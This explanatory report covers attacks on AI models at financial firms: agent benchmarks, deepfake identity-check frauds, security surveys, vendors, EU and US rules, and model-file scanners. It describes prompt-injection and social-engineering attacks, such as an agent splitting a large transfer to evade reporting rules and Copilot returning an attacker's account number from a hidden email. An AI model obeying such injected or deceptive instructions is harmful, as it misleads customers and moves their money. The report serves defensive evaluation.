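A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent tends not to act at all. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks under the agent's default instructions, but in the records the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. If a bank responded to customer complaints about these delays by instructing its agent to be more decisive, the agent might become easier to attack.

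Attackers can also reword their text until it works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against text that a program revised up to six times, based only on which versions had succeeded. The main results combine banking with messaging and travel tasks. One filter blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but 28% of the reworded attacks got past it.

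Defences that restrict what the agent can do worked better than those that try to recognise malicious text. The reworded attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 52.4% of tests with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those the user's request needs. Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five main models. When there was no attack, DRIFT, which plans the permitted steps in advance, reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

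Another restrictive defence, ROPE, also did well, but four of *AutoDojo*'s six authors developed it. ROPE accepts sensitive details, such as a payee, only if they come from the user. This protects customers who type in the account number themselves, but if a customer asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the payee's details come from the file instead. A bank could solve this by letting the agent pay only companies that the customer has paid before.

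Ma and colleagues found that agents were most vulnerable when the user let outside text determine what the agent did, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these tests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. A banking app could reduce this risk by asking the customer to choose an action from a menu before the agent opens any document.

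### Tests with dishonest customers

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests direct attacks on agents in 31 simulated financial workflows, including loan approval, claims review and international transfers. It applies eight attack techniques to each of 107 weaknesses, for a total of 856 attacks. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a specific rule, for example by approving a loan above the limit. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each of the ten models, and for how many weaknesses at least one technique worked.

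| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |

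The second column matters more when an attacker can keep trying. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, although it failed slightly more often overall. Yang and colleagues do not report how many legitimate requests each model completed. They observed that the Claude models tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, which may be safer but slows down honest customers.

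In one successful attack, the user claimed that the IT department was testing the system and asked the agent to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts. The agent complied, which would have avoided the reporting rules for large transfers. A limit in the payment software would have stopped this whatever the user claimed.

Some other cases are less clear. In one, a claimant said his father had just died and asked for the insurance payment before sending the documents. The agent refused but offered to prioritise the review. The researchers recorded this as a partial success for the attacker, though many insurers would consider the agent's response good service.

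Yang and colleagues conclude that insurance tasks are the most vulnerable, with attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeding 65.2% of the time. But the paper's list of scenarios puts automated claims review under credit, while the insurance group contains supply-chain lending, wealth products, loan collection and trust products. Unless the list is wrong, the result is weak evidence of how vulnerable insurers are.

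Pai and Xian (2026) tested longer conversations in a benchmark also called *FraudBench*, which is unrelated to the one on loan and card data. The agents worked for a simulated bank with 125 customers and 698 internal policy documents, and could reset PINs, change contact details and transfer money. A language model played the fraudulent caller. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 64.5% of the 107 attacks, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%.

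Prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions, was one of the easier attacks to resist. The four agents together withstood 27 of 36 such attempts, but only 5 of 36 involving money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. Some attacks depended on what the caller had said earlier. For example, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but the agent should refuse it if the caller has already admitted the money is someone else's payroll. A bank that tested only for prompt injection would miss these failures.

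These results are preliminary. Each attack ran only once, and the same small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, both played the caller and judged the conversations. The judge did not directly check what had happened to the accounts, so it may have missed some unsafe actions. The tests included no honest customers, so it is unknown how many the agents would have turned away. The agents also had the advantage of being given the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find these documents itself, the share of attacks it withstood fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

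## How often have such attacks happened to financial firms?

The agents in those tests worked for simulated banks. There is much less evidence from real firms, and it is of several kinds. In a confirmed attack on a model, investigators have established that someone altered an input, the training data or the model itself to change its answers. In many other frauds, the criminal got past a model, but nobody has shown that he did anything to mislead it. Researchers also stage attacks to demonstrate a weakness, without stealing anything. Companies also survey security managers about the attacks they believe their firms have had.

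MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems that labels each case as an incident or an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *Financial Harm*, which copies part of the database, lists ten cases, five of which are exercises. Of the five incidents, two involve identity checks for government agencies, two involve stolen computing power or stolen access to language models, and one involves a deepfake tool on sale to criminals. None of the ten summaries names a bank or insurer that lost money.

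### Fake faces at banks and lenders

The best-documented attack on banks took place in Hong Kong between September 2024 and April 2025. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*, a criminal ring blended its members' faces with the photos on identity cards reported lost. The members then uploaded the altered cards with selfies, which could match because each card now partly showed the member's own face.

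The ring sent 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*. It used the accounts to apply for loans and credit cards worth about HK$220,000 (US$28,000). The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a written answer to the legislature in June 2026, confirms that the altered images passed the banks' facial recognition. The government's answer is a strong source, but it describes arrests, not convictions.

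Press accounts also mention HK$190 million. According to the government's answer, this money was laundered through "stooge" accounts, and police also arrested the account holders. Most of them had presumably opened the accounts under their own names, so the figure does not measure the damage from fooling a face check.

The ring succeeded with 83% of its 23 applications, but this doesn't show how well such checks work in general, because the case would probably never have reached the newspapers if every application had failed. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, still considers existing checks effective. It nevertheless plans to start testing an extra step in 2026. This step reads the chip in the identity card, which altering a photograph of the card would not change, and compares the data with immigration records.

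An earlier, much less successful Hong Kong ring used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to submit up to 90 loan applications between September 2022 and July 2023. Lenders approved four, for a total of HK$200,000, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. The South China Morning Post reported that at least 20 of the applications used deepfakes, and Fox News reported that lenders approved one of those, for about US$8,900.

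These figures imply that about 5% of the applications with deepfakes succeeded, compared with about 4% of the other 70, so the deepfakes made no visible difference to the ring's success rate. It is unclear how many applications the face checks caught, because a lender can also refuse a loan for reasons such as low income.

In mainland China, a man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. These details come from the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, so they are less reliable than the Hong Kong government's account.

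### Larger sums at government agencies

The largest sum linked to such an attack comes from a tax fraud in Shanghai, which MITRE (2023) describes as an attack on a facial recognition system with "losses of over $77 million". South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that, starting in 2018, two people bought high-definition photographs on the black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. They then used a modified phone to send this video to the tax authority's identity check in place of live camera footage.

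This was a real attack on a model, but the $77 million that ATLAS says the fraudsters collected is misleading. They used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices with a total face value of 500 million yuan, then worth about US$76 million. According to the newspaper, they made far less, in the millions of yuan. A court jailed them and imposed fines of up to 70,000 yuan, Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. A second database, AVID, also gives the $77 million figure in *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), but its description matches ATLAS's word for word, so the two don't confirm each other.

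A man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and withdrew at least $3.4 million. He obtained forged driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs. He then wore the same wigs in the selfies he sent to ID.me, the company that checked claimants' identities. The US Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* confirms the conviction, which also covered a second fraud.

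ATLAS lists this case as an attack on AI, but the face comparison was correct, because both pictures showed the same man. The system failed by accepting a forged licence. A bank with a perfect face-matching model would also be vulnerable if it could not recognise forged documents.

Deepfakes can also cause losses by deceiving employees, which securing a company's models would not prevent. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million, according to the Hong Kong Government.

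### What official figures count

American banks have to report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the U.S. Treasury's financial crime unit. In November 2024, the unit issued an alert about deepfakes aimed at financial institutions (FinCEN, 2024). It had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes over the previous two years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on identifying deepfakes targeting financial institutions* (2024). Banks often found the fakes when they re-examined the documents used to open an account, which suggests the original check had missed them. Global Relay's *FinCEN alert on fraud schemes involving deepfake media* adds that criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-made, and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds.

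An increase in reports may partly reflect greater attention to deepfakes. RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024) explains that FinCEN also asked banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in such reports. The term makes the reports easier to count, but the total would include mistaken suspicions and omit fakes that banks didn't notice.

Hong Kong's police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026 and no deepfake-related scams, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). However, the police do not break down identity misuse by method. In a separate answer about blackmail, the Hong Kong Government said that police treat AI as a tool for committing crimes rather than a category of crime. The count of zero may therefore cover only scams that deceive people, and not the use of fake faces to get past a bank's software.

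Even if the police missed many cases, the losses could be small compared with other fraud. Hong Kong recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, with losses of HK$8.1 billion, according to RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026). A hundred rings that each obtained HK$220,000 in loans and cards would account for less than 0.3% of those losses. This comparison leaves out the money that criminals launder through fraudulently opened accounts.

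### Attacks on other models

There appear to be no equally well-documented attacks on the tabular models that score payments, loans or insurance applications. Federal Reserve Financial Services warns of payments made to look normal but gives no case in which they fooled a particular bank's model. The public evidence on the malicious LiteLLM packages does not confirm a breach at any bank or insurer either.

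Most public evidence of attacks on chatbots and assistants comes from demonstrations. In one demonstration in August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity sent an e-mail with hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's documents and messages. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot returned the attacker's account number and presented it as a reliable result. A real attacker could use this method to redirect a large payment.

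The identity-checking company iProov has shown that an attack similar to the one in Shanghai can work on mobile phones. In a test environment, its staff used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass a check meant to confirm that a live person was present, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025). iProov (2025) calls the weakness critical, but the company sells protection against it.

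ATLAS classifies ProKYC, the deepfake tool on sale to criminals, as an incident rather than an exercise. ProKYC produces fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at firms such as cryptocurrency exchanges. The product's existence suggests that criminals want it, but the ATLAS summary lists no victims, so it doesn't show how often buyers succeed.

### What HiddenLayer's surveys measured

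HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders for its 2026 threat report, and 31% did not know whether their organisation had had an AI security breach in the past 12 months. The press release describes this as "over a third", but it is slightly under a third. The web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers instead to research from more than 500 security professionals. Neither source gives the wording of the question, a definition of a breach or the number of respondents who worked in finance.

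If the 250 leaders were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. But people who agree to answer questions about AI security may differ from those who don't. The 31% is also the share who were unsure whether they had been breached, not the share who had been. A company that keeps no records of what its chatbot does would give the same answer as one investigating a suspected theft.

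The survey also found that 53% admitted withholding reports of a breach for fear of a backlash. The press release does not specify whether this is 53% of all respondents or only of those whose organisations had a breach. If it is 53% of all respondents, more than half of the organisations had a breach at some point. Otherwise, the figure does not measure how common breaches are.

HiddenLayer has described an earlier survey result in ways that mean different things. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that 74% of IT leaders "definitely know if they had an AI breach" in 2024, which would include leaders who were sure they had not had one. In a press release about the same survey, HiddenLayer changed this to 74% "definitely knowing they had" a breach. In a blog post, HiddenLayer also counted all 74% as victims and added that 98% believed they had probably had a breach.

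The 2026 result fits the original wording better, because if 31% did not know whether they had had a breach, 69% did know, which is close to 74%. Earlier figures are also inconsistent. HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 150 respondents and reported that 77% of companies had identified a breach in the past year, but the next year's press release gave that figure as 67%. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how many organisations had a breach.

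### Other surveys

Surveys by other organisations produce very different percentages, partly because they ask about different events. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders about the previous 12 months. The other figures below come from three reports published in 2026: Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* and Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*. NeuralTrust and Darktrace are security companies.

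| Survey | What organisations reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | A deepfake attack on people or automated processes | 62% |
| Gartner | An attack on an AI application through its prompt | 32% |
| Gartner | An attack on the infrastructure of generative AI applications | 29% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | An AI "near-miss" | 39% |
| NeuralTrust | At least one breach related to an AI agent | 20% |
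| Darktrace | A significant impact from AI-powered threats | 73% |

Gartner's figure of 32% is the closest to a rate of attacks on models, but it may include attacks that failed. Darktrace's 73% concerns criminals' use of AI against any target, not only models. All of these figures cover organisations in general, so they do not give a rate for banks and insurers.

Survey answers also depend on who responds. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners answering the same question said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. HiddenLayer and Gartner surveyed leaders, who may not hear about every incident or may describe a minor one as an attack.

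### Why the true number could be much higher or lower

The number of public cases depends on how many attacks firms notice, understand and disclose:

public cases = N × d × r × p

If firms detect 20% of the attacks on their models and recognise 25% of those as attacks on a model, and 10% of the recognised attacks become public, then 1,000 attacks produce five public cases. If each of these shares were twice as high, five public cases would represent only 125 attacks.

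All three shares are probably low. When a customer disputes a payment that evaded a fraud model, the bank usually has no reason to record more than "card fraud". A firm whose pricing model has been copied still has the original and may not notice. Firms that discover an attack have reasons to keep quiet, because publicity could worry customers and teach other criminals the method.

Security companies' figures can overstate the number of attacks if they count many kinds of event as an AI breach. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, respondents most often cited malware in public model and code repositories as the source of breaches (35%). Such malware may not affect any model's decisions. HiddenLayer also has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. When HiddenLayer (2026) announced $100 million in new funding in September, it cited the "nearly a third" of organisations that could not say whether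 they had had a breach.

### What rate can be estimated?

Fake faces got past checks at financial firms in at least three public cases, involving the two Hong Kong rings and the man in Nanjing. The loans, cards and thefts directly linked to those faces total roughly US$40,000. These figures are minimums. They can't be used to calculate a rate for the industry, because the number of attempts is unknown and the cases come from police investigations, not a random sample. For fraud, credit and insurance pricing models, the evidence does not support even a useful minimum.

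A bank could estimate part of the rate by re-examining a random sample of the applications its identity check accepted. If it found no fakes among 300, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted applications were fake, provided the second examination was good enough to catch them. A supervisor could ask many banks to do this with the same definition of a fake, and publish the combined result without naming any of them.

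## Who sells protection for models, and why do banks and insurers buy it?

Several companies sell protection against attacks on financial firms' models, although few such attacks have become public. HiddenLayer's founders came from antivirus software and one of Giskard's founders came from data science, which partly explains why their products cover different attacks.

### HiddenLayer

Christopher Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard worked together at Cylance, a company that used machine learning to recognise malware. HiddenLayer traces its origin to 2019, when attackers found weaknesses in Cylance's model and worked out how to build malicious files that it would classify as safe, a type of attack called evasion. In SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform*, Sestito explained that anyone who can get past the model can get past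 the entire security product.

HiddenLayer calls the people responsible "attackers", but Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI Machine Learning Development* attributes the bypass to researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company. If so, the event was closer to what MITRE's ATLAS database calls an exercise than to a crime, though it exposed a real weakness in a product that customers relied on. HiddenLayer describes what the files could have done to Cylance's customers but does not name any customers that were infected.

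HiddenLayer launched publicly in July 2022. Its main product was software for detecting and stopping attacks on models in use, according to DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models* (2022) reported that by October the company also sold a model scanner and a reporting tool. In its launch announcement, HiddenLayer cited a Gartner forecast that 30% of AI cyberattacks in 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Because the forecast covered only the share of attacks, buyers could not tell from it how many to expect.

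Two large financial companies have invested in HiddenLayer. Capital One Ventures, the investment arm of an American bank, joined a $50 million funding round in September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cybersecurity startup HiddenLayer raises $50M* (2023). Morgan Stanley joined a $100 million round led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital in September 2026, bringing the total raised to about $156 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). These investments don't show that either company uses HiddenLayer's software to protect its own models.

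HiddenLayer claims that its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in the past year and that it signed more than 50 new customers. It lists banking, insurance, securities brokerage and accounting among their sectors, without naming the firms or giving a number for each sector. SiliconANGLE reports that Sestito put recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. If both claims are right, recurring revenue was below $10 million a year earlier, so the growth rate partly reflects a small starting point. Some of the revenue may come from one customer, an unnamed AI developer with more than 700 million weekly users.

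HiddenLayer's *Secure AI Innovation for Financial Services*, a sales page, claims that leading banks and fintechs use the company's products. The page quotes seven people in support. It lists none of them as currently working for a bank or insurer, though one is a former head of security at the insurer AIG. Two of the seven also appear on HiddenLayer's list of advisers.

### Giskard

Alex Combessie and Jean-Marie John-Mathews founded Giskard in Paris in 2021. Combessie had spent five years at Dataiku, which makes software for data scientists, and had seen models fail after deployment, according to AI Pulse's *Alex Combessie*, a conference biography. Startup To Follow, a website that profiles young companies, lists the EU's EIC Accelerator and the French public investment bank Bpifrance among Giskard's investors.

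The biography names BNP Paribas and SG, presumably Société Générale, as users. Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back* (2026) names BNP Paribas and the insurer AXA. Both lists probably come from Giskard, because the second is from an article based on an interview with John-Mathews. They are therefore weaker evidence than a statement from the banks or AXA would be. Neither list shows how many models each firm tests or whether it pays for the product.

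Giskard's best-known product is a free, open-source library for testing models. Version 2 could automatically scan a tabular model for poor performance, bias and lack of robustness. Version 3 focuses on language-model agents. Developers can still connect other machine learning models to it, but Giskard does not plan to bring back the automatic tabular scan, according to the library's documentation, *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*. A bank that wants to test a gradient boosting model therefore has to use version 2 or write many of the tests itself.

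The new library generates attacks on an agent from a plain-language description of it, such as "a chatbot that answers questions about home insurance". It needs a language model to write the attacks and judge some of the answers. An insurer that uses an outside supplier's model for this must pay for the queries and may reveal details of its agent to that supplier.

Giskard Hub, the paid platform, adds features large firms tend to want. NeuronFeed's *What Giskard does*, an entry in a startup directory, lists audit trails, control over which employees can see what, and installation on the customer's own computers.

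Giskard launched a third product, Guards, on 30 April 2026. It is a guardrail, software that checks and may block what goes into or comes out of a language model. *Securing AI agents with Europe's first sovereign guardrail platform* (Rivera Campos and Combessie, 2026) claims that Guards also inspects an agent's tool calls and the values in them, such as a payee's account number. A bank can run Guards on its own machines, so customers' messages do not have to go to Giskard.

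One of Giskard's main selling points is that ordinary guardrails block too many honest customers, such as someone who writes "fraud claim" because a thief has used her card. Rivera Campos and Combessie say that up to 40% of the requests such guardrails block are harmless. Tech.eu reports that the guardrails block up to 40% of legitimate requests, which would be far worse. If a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, including 100 attacks, and its guardrail blocks 90 attacks and 60 harmless messages, then 40% of the blocked messages are harmless, but only 0.6% of the harmless messages are blocked. Blocking 40% of the harmless messages would mean blocking 3,960. Neither source names the guardrails or the test behind the figure, so a bank should ask Giskard for both.

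### Which attacks do the products cover?

The table below shows what the companies claim, based on their own descriptions and press reports. Later sections examine how well these techniques work.

| Threat | HiddenLayer | Giskard |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a fraud or credit model | AI Runtime Security monitors the model in use | Version 2 of the library tests robustness before use |
| False labels in the bank's own training data | No specific claim | No specific claim |
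| Backdoor in a downloaded model | AI Supply Chain Security scans the model | No specific claim |
| Malicious code in a model file or library | AI Supply Chain Security scans for it | No specific claim |
| Model extraction | AI Runtime Security looks for attempts to steal the model | No specific claim |
| Membership inference | No specific claim | No specific claim |
| Prompt injection | Attack simulation before use, AI Runtime Security in use | Library and Hub before use, Guards in use |
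| An agent misusing its tools | Agentic Runtime Security | Guards |
| Wrong answers without an attacker | No specific claim | Library and Hub before use, Guards in use |

HiddenLayer advertises protection from "inference attacks", but this does not seem to mean membership inference, because the company uses the same term for the attack on Cylance, which was evasion. A buyer worried about customers' privacy would need to ask which attack a supplier means.

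Neither company claims to catch a bribed investigator who enters false fraud labels. HiddenLayer offers to list a bank's datasets, which might help the bank trace where a bad record came from, but the bank can't tell from a list which labels are false. Banks still depend mostly on their own audits and record-keeping for this threat.

Both companies are concentrating on agents. HiddenLayer plans to spend its new funding on runtime protection for them, including a product for agents that write software. According to AI Engineer's *AI Security*, this product can remove secret keys from an agent's data and block unsafe commands. It could help a bank whose programmers use such agents, but it would not protect a fraud model from a thief who changes the amount of a payment.

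### Rivals and their new owners

Larger technology companies have bought or agreed to buy several companies that sell protection for models. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. F5, which sells systems for delivering and protecting web applications, agreed the same year to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. Paladin Capital Group, an investor in CalypsoAI since 2020, says the company had raised more than $40 million and sold tools for attacking and protecting generative AI systems.

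A bank that already buys from F5 may now find CalypsoAI's technology easier to adopt, because it has vetted the supplier. But F5 plans to build the technology into its existing platform, so a bank that chose CalypsoAI as a separate product may have to move to that platform or look for another supplier. HiddenLayer and Giskard remain independent, but either could also be sold, so a bank should plan how it would replace them.

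Some companies now sell tests of other companies' protection. In June 2026, Mindgard launched GuardBuster, which tests whether guardrails withstand attackers who change their tactics (Salivio, 2026, *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails*). The *AutoDojo* tests showed that guardrails can be weak against such attackers, but Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding that they fail.

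### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Systems must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These measures must suit the risks, but the article does not require any particular product or technique.

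*Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists two high-risk uses in finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Models that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. The list also excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as software that compares a selfie with a passport.

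The Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, an analysis by an Irish law firm, explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. Anti-money-laundering models and models that only manage insurance claims will usually fall outside the high-risk category. But a life insurer's pricing model remains high-risk even if it also screens for fraud. If an agent's intended purpose includes credit scoring, the whole system counts as high-risk, even if most customers use it to ask about opening hours.

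These categories are a poor guide to where attacks happen. The Act classes credit scoring models as high-risk but not face checks, which are the target of the best-documented attacks on banks. This is because the Act mainly addresses harm to the people a system assesses, and a biased credit model can deny someone a loan even if nobody has attacked it.

The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help firms comply were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Giskard advertises Guards as having ready-made rules for the AI Act. Such rules may help a firm organise its work, but until the standards are finished, they depend heavily on the supplier's interpretation of the law.

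For private firms, systems already in use on that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 might therefore avoid the new duties for years. The outcome is less clear if the lender retrains the model every few months. New data alone may not change the design, but adding features or replacing logistic regression with gradient boosting might.

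### What the EU requires of technology buyers

A bank must attend to the security of its fraud model even though the AI Act does not class it as high-risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to manage the risks of their technology in general. They must test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier supports an important function, they also need a contractual right to inspect it and a plan for leaving it.

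If a bank buys a chatbot from a supplier that runs it through a gateway such as LiteLLM, the bank remains responsible for managing the risk even though it didn't choose the gateway. The bank might require the supplier to let it switch off the chatbot without losing customer records.

Buying a security service can create the same kind of dependence. If a monitoring company receives every customer message, an attack on that company could expose them. If its software must approve each payment before the bank sends it, a failure could stop payments. The bank has to assess these risks as it would for any other supplier, and decide in advance whether payments should continue when the monitoring fails.

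### What American supervisors expect

For 15 years, the main American guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7. Three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and advises them to test models before use, monitor them afterwards and have independent experts challenge them.

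Unlike the AI Act, this guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

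The guidance covers fraud and credit models but leaves out generative AI and agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly changing. The agencies expect banks to decide for themselves what controls these systems need. They also said they would ask banks about their use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described this request as planned.

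| Model | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Covered by the US guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Card-fraud detection | No | Yes |
| Money-laundering detection | Usually not | Yes |
| Comparing a selfie with an identity card | No | Probably |
| Life and health insurance pricing | Yes | No, the guidance is for banks |
| Car and home insurance pricing | No | No, the guidance is for banks |
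| Customer-service agent | Only if its purpose includes a high-risk use | No |

HiddenLayer and Giskard now concentrate on systems like the customer-service agent in the last row. A bank may have no specific duty for such a system under the AI Act's high-risk rules or the American guidance. General duties still apply, including those under DORA in Europe, and a bank that lets an agent make payments has an obvious reason to protect it.

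The guidance uses some of the same terms as security companies but with different meanings. Its "ongoing monitoring" means checking whether a model still works as expected when customers, products or markets change. A bank may need both this and monitoring for attacks, because a product that detects attacks might miss a credit model that rising interest rates have made less accurate, and a monthly accuracy report might miss a thief who got past the fraud model 20 times.

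A bank that buys a model is still expected to understand the model's design, data and performance, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The bank's own staff or outsiders can validate the model. HiddenLayer promises on its sales page that its controls are "aligned with" the frameworks of American banking agencies, but this does not mean that the agencies have approved the product or that buying it replaces validation.

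### Why buy a product if the law does not require one?

A lender could address many of the threats listed in Article 15 without a specialised product. It could verify applicants' incomes, record who entered each label, round the scores that outsiders see and avoid model files that can run code. It would also need to document why these measures suit its risks and test whether they work. This may be enough for a lender with one credit model that its own staff built.

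A security product is more attractive to a firm with many models or agents. Suppose a bank has 200 models and its staff need two days to check each one for security weaknesses. Checking them all once would take one person 400 working days, or nearly two years. If software reduced the work to two hours per model, it would take about 50 days. The software would save less time if it produced many false alarms, because staff would have to investigate them.

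Banks and insurers also buy protection for the supplier's specialist knowledge. A bank's data scientists may be good at predicting defaults but have little experience of hiding instructions in an invoice or searching a model file for malicious code. A supplier that works with many firms can also update its tests when it sees a new attack. This is harder for a small bank, which might see such an attack only once, if at all.

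Some firms may also want independent evidence to show a supervisor, a board or a large customer. The American guidance recommends that the people who challenge a model be independent enough to be objective. An outside tester could meet this condition, but a testing tool would not if the team that built the model chose the tests and decided which failures to report.

Fear may also help to sell these products. In HiddenLayer's funding announcement, Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, an investor in the company, argued that companies do not shift budgets this quickly "unless a problem is urgent". But buyers may have suffered attacks, or they may be worried about new agents, upcoming laws or surveys published by the companies that sell the protection. Sales could rise for any of these reasons, so higher sales are not good evidence of how often attacks happen or whether the products stop them.

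## Do model scanners and signatures stop tampered models?

Model scanners inspect a model file for malicious code or tampering before anyone loads it. Researchers have run several free scanners on the same collections of harmless and malicious files, which provides better evidence than sales figures.

### How a scan works

Suppose a bank's data scientist downloads a language model for summarising fraud cases. The scanner first works out the file's format. The file extension is a poor guide, since Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that several formats can use ".bin". A careful scanner also examines the first few bytes, which often identify the format, and unpacks any archive to find the files inside.

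If the archive contains a pickle file, which can run code while it loads, the scanner lists the file's instructions without running them. These instructions work on a stack, a pile of values in which each new value goes on top. One instruction imports a function and puts it on the stack, others add the values it needs, and another removes them all and calls the function. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function, those that call one and those that alter an existing object.

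The scanner then compares the names of the imported functions with a list. A model that summarises text does not need a function that starts other programs, so that function would cause an alert.

Some formats also store the model's computation graph. The scanner searches this graph for operations that read files or contact other computers, and for added branches that could replace the model's answer when a trigger appears.

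Finally, the scanner reports what it found or blocks the file. Hugging Face displays a warning and lets the user decide. JFrog (2025), which sells software security tools, offers a gateway that stops employees from downloading models it rates as high-risk.

### Deny-lists, allow-lists and isolated loading

A deny-list blocks only the functions on it, so it may miss an attack that uses a function nobody has considered. An allow-list would stop that attack because it permits only listed functions, but it may also block a harmless model that uses an unlisted one.

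Both have trouble with functions that have legitimate and malicious uses. For example, getattr looks up part of an object by name. Popular image-recognition models use it to find their own prediction function, but an attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to solve this by recording how the file uses each risky function and asking a language model to judge whether the use is malicious.

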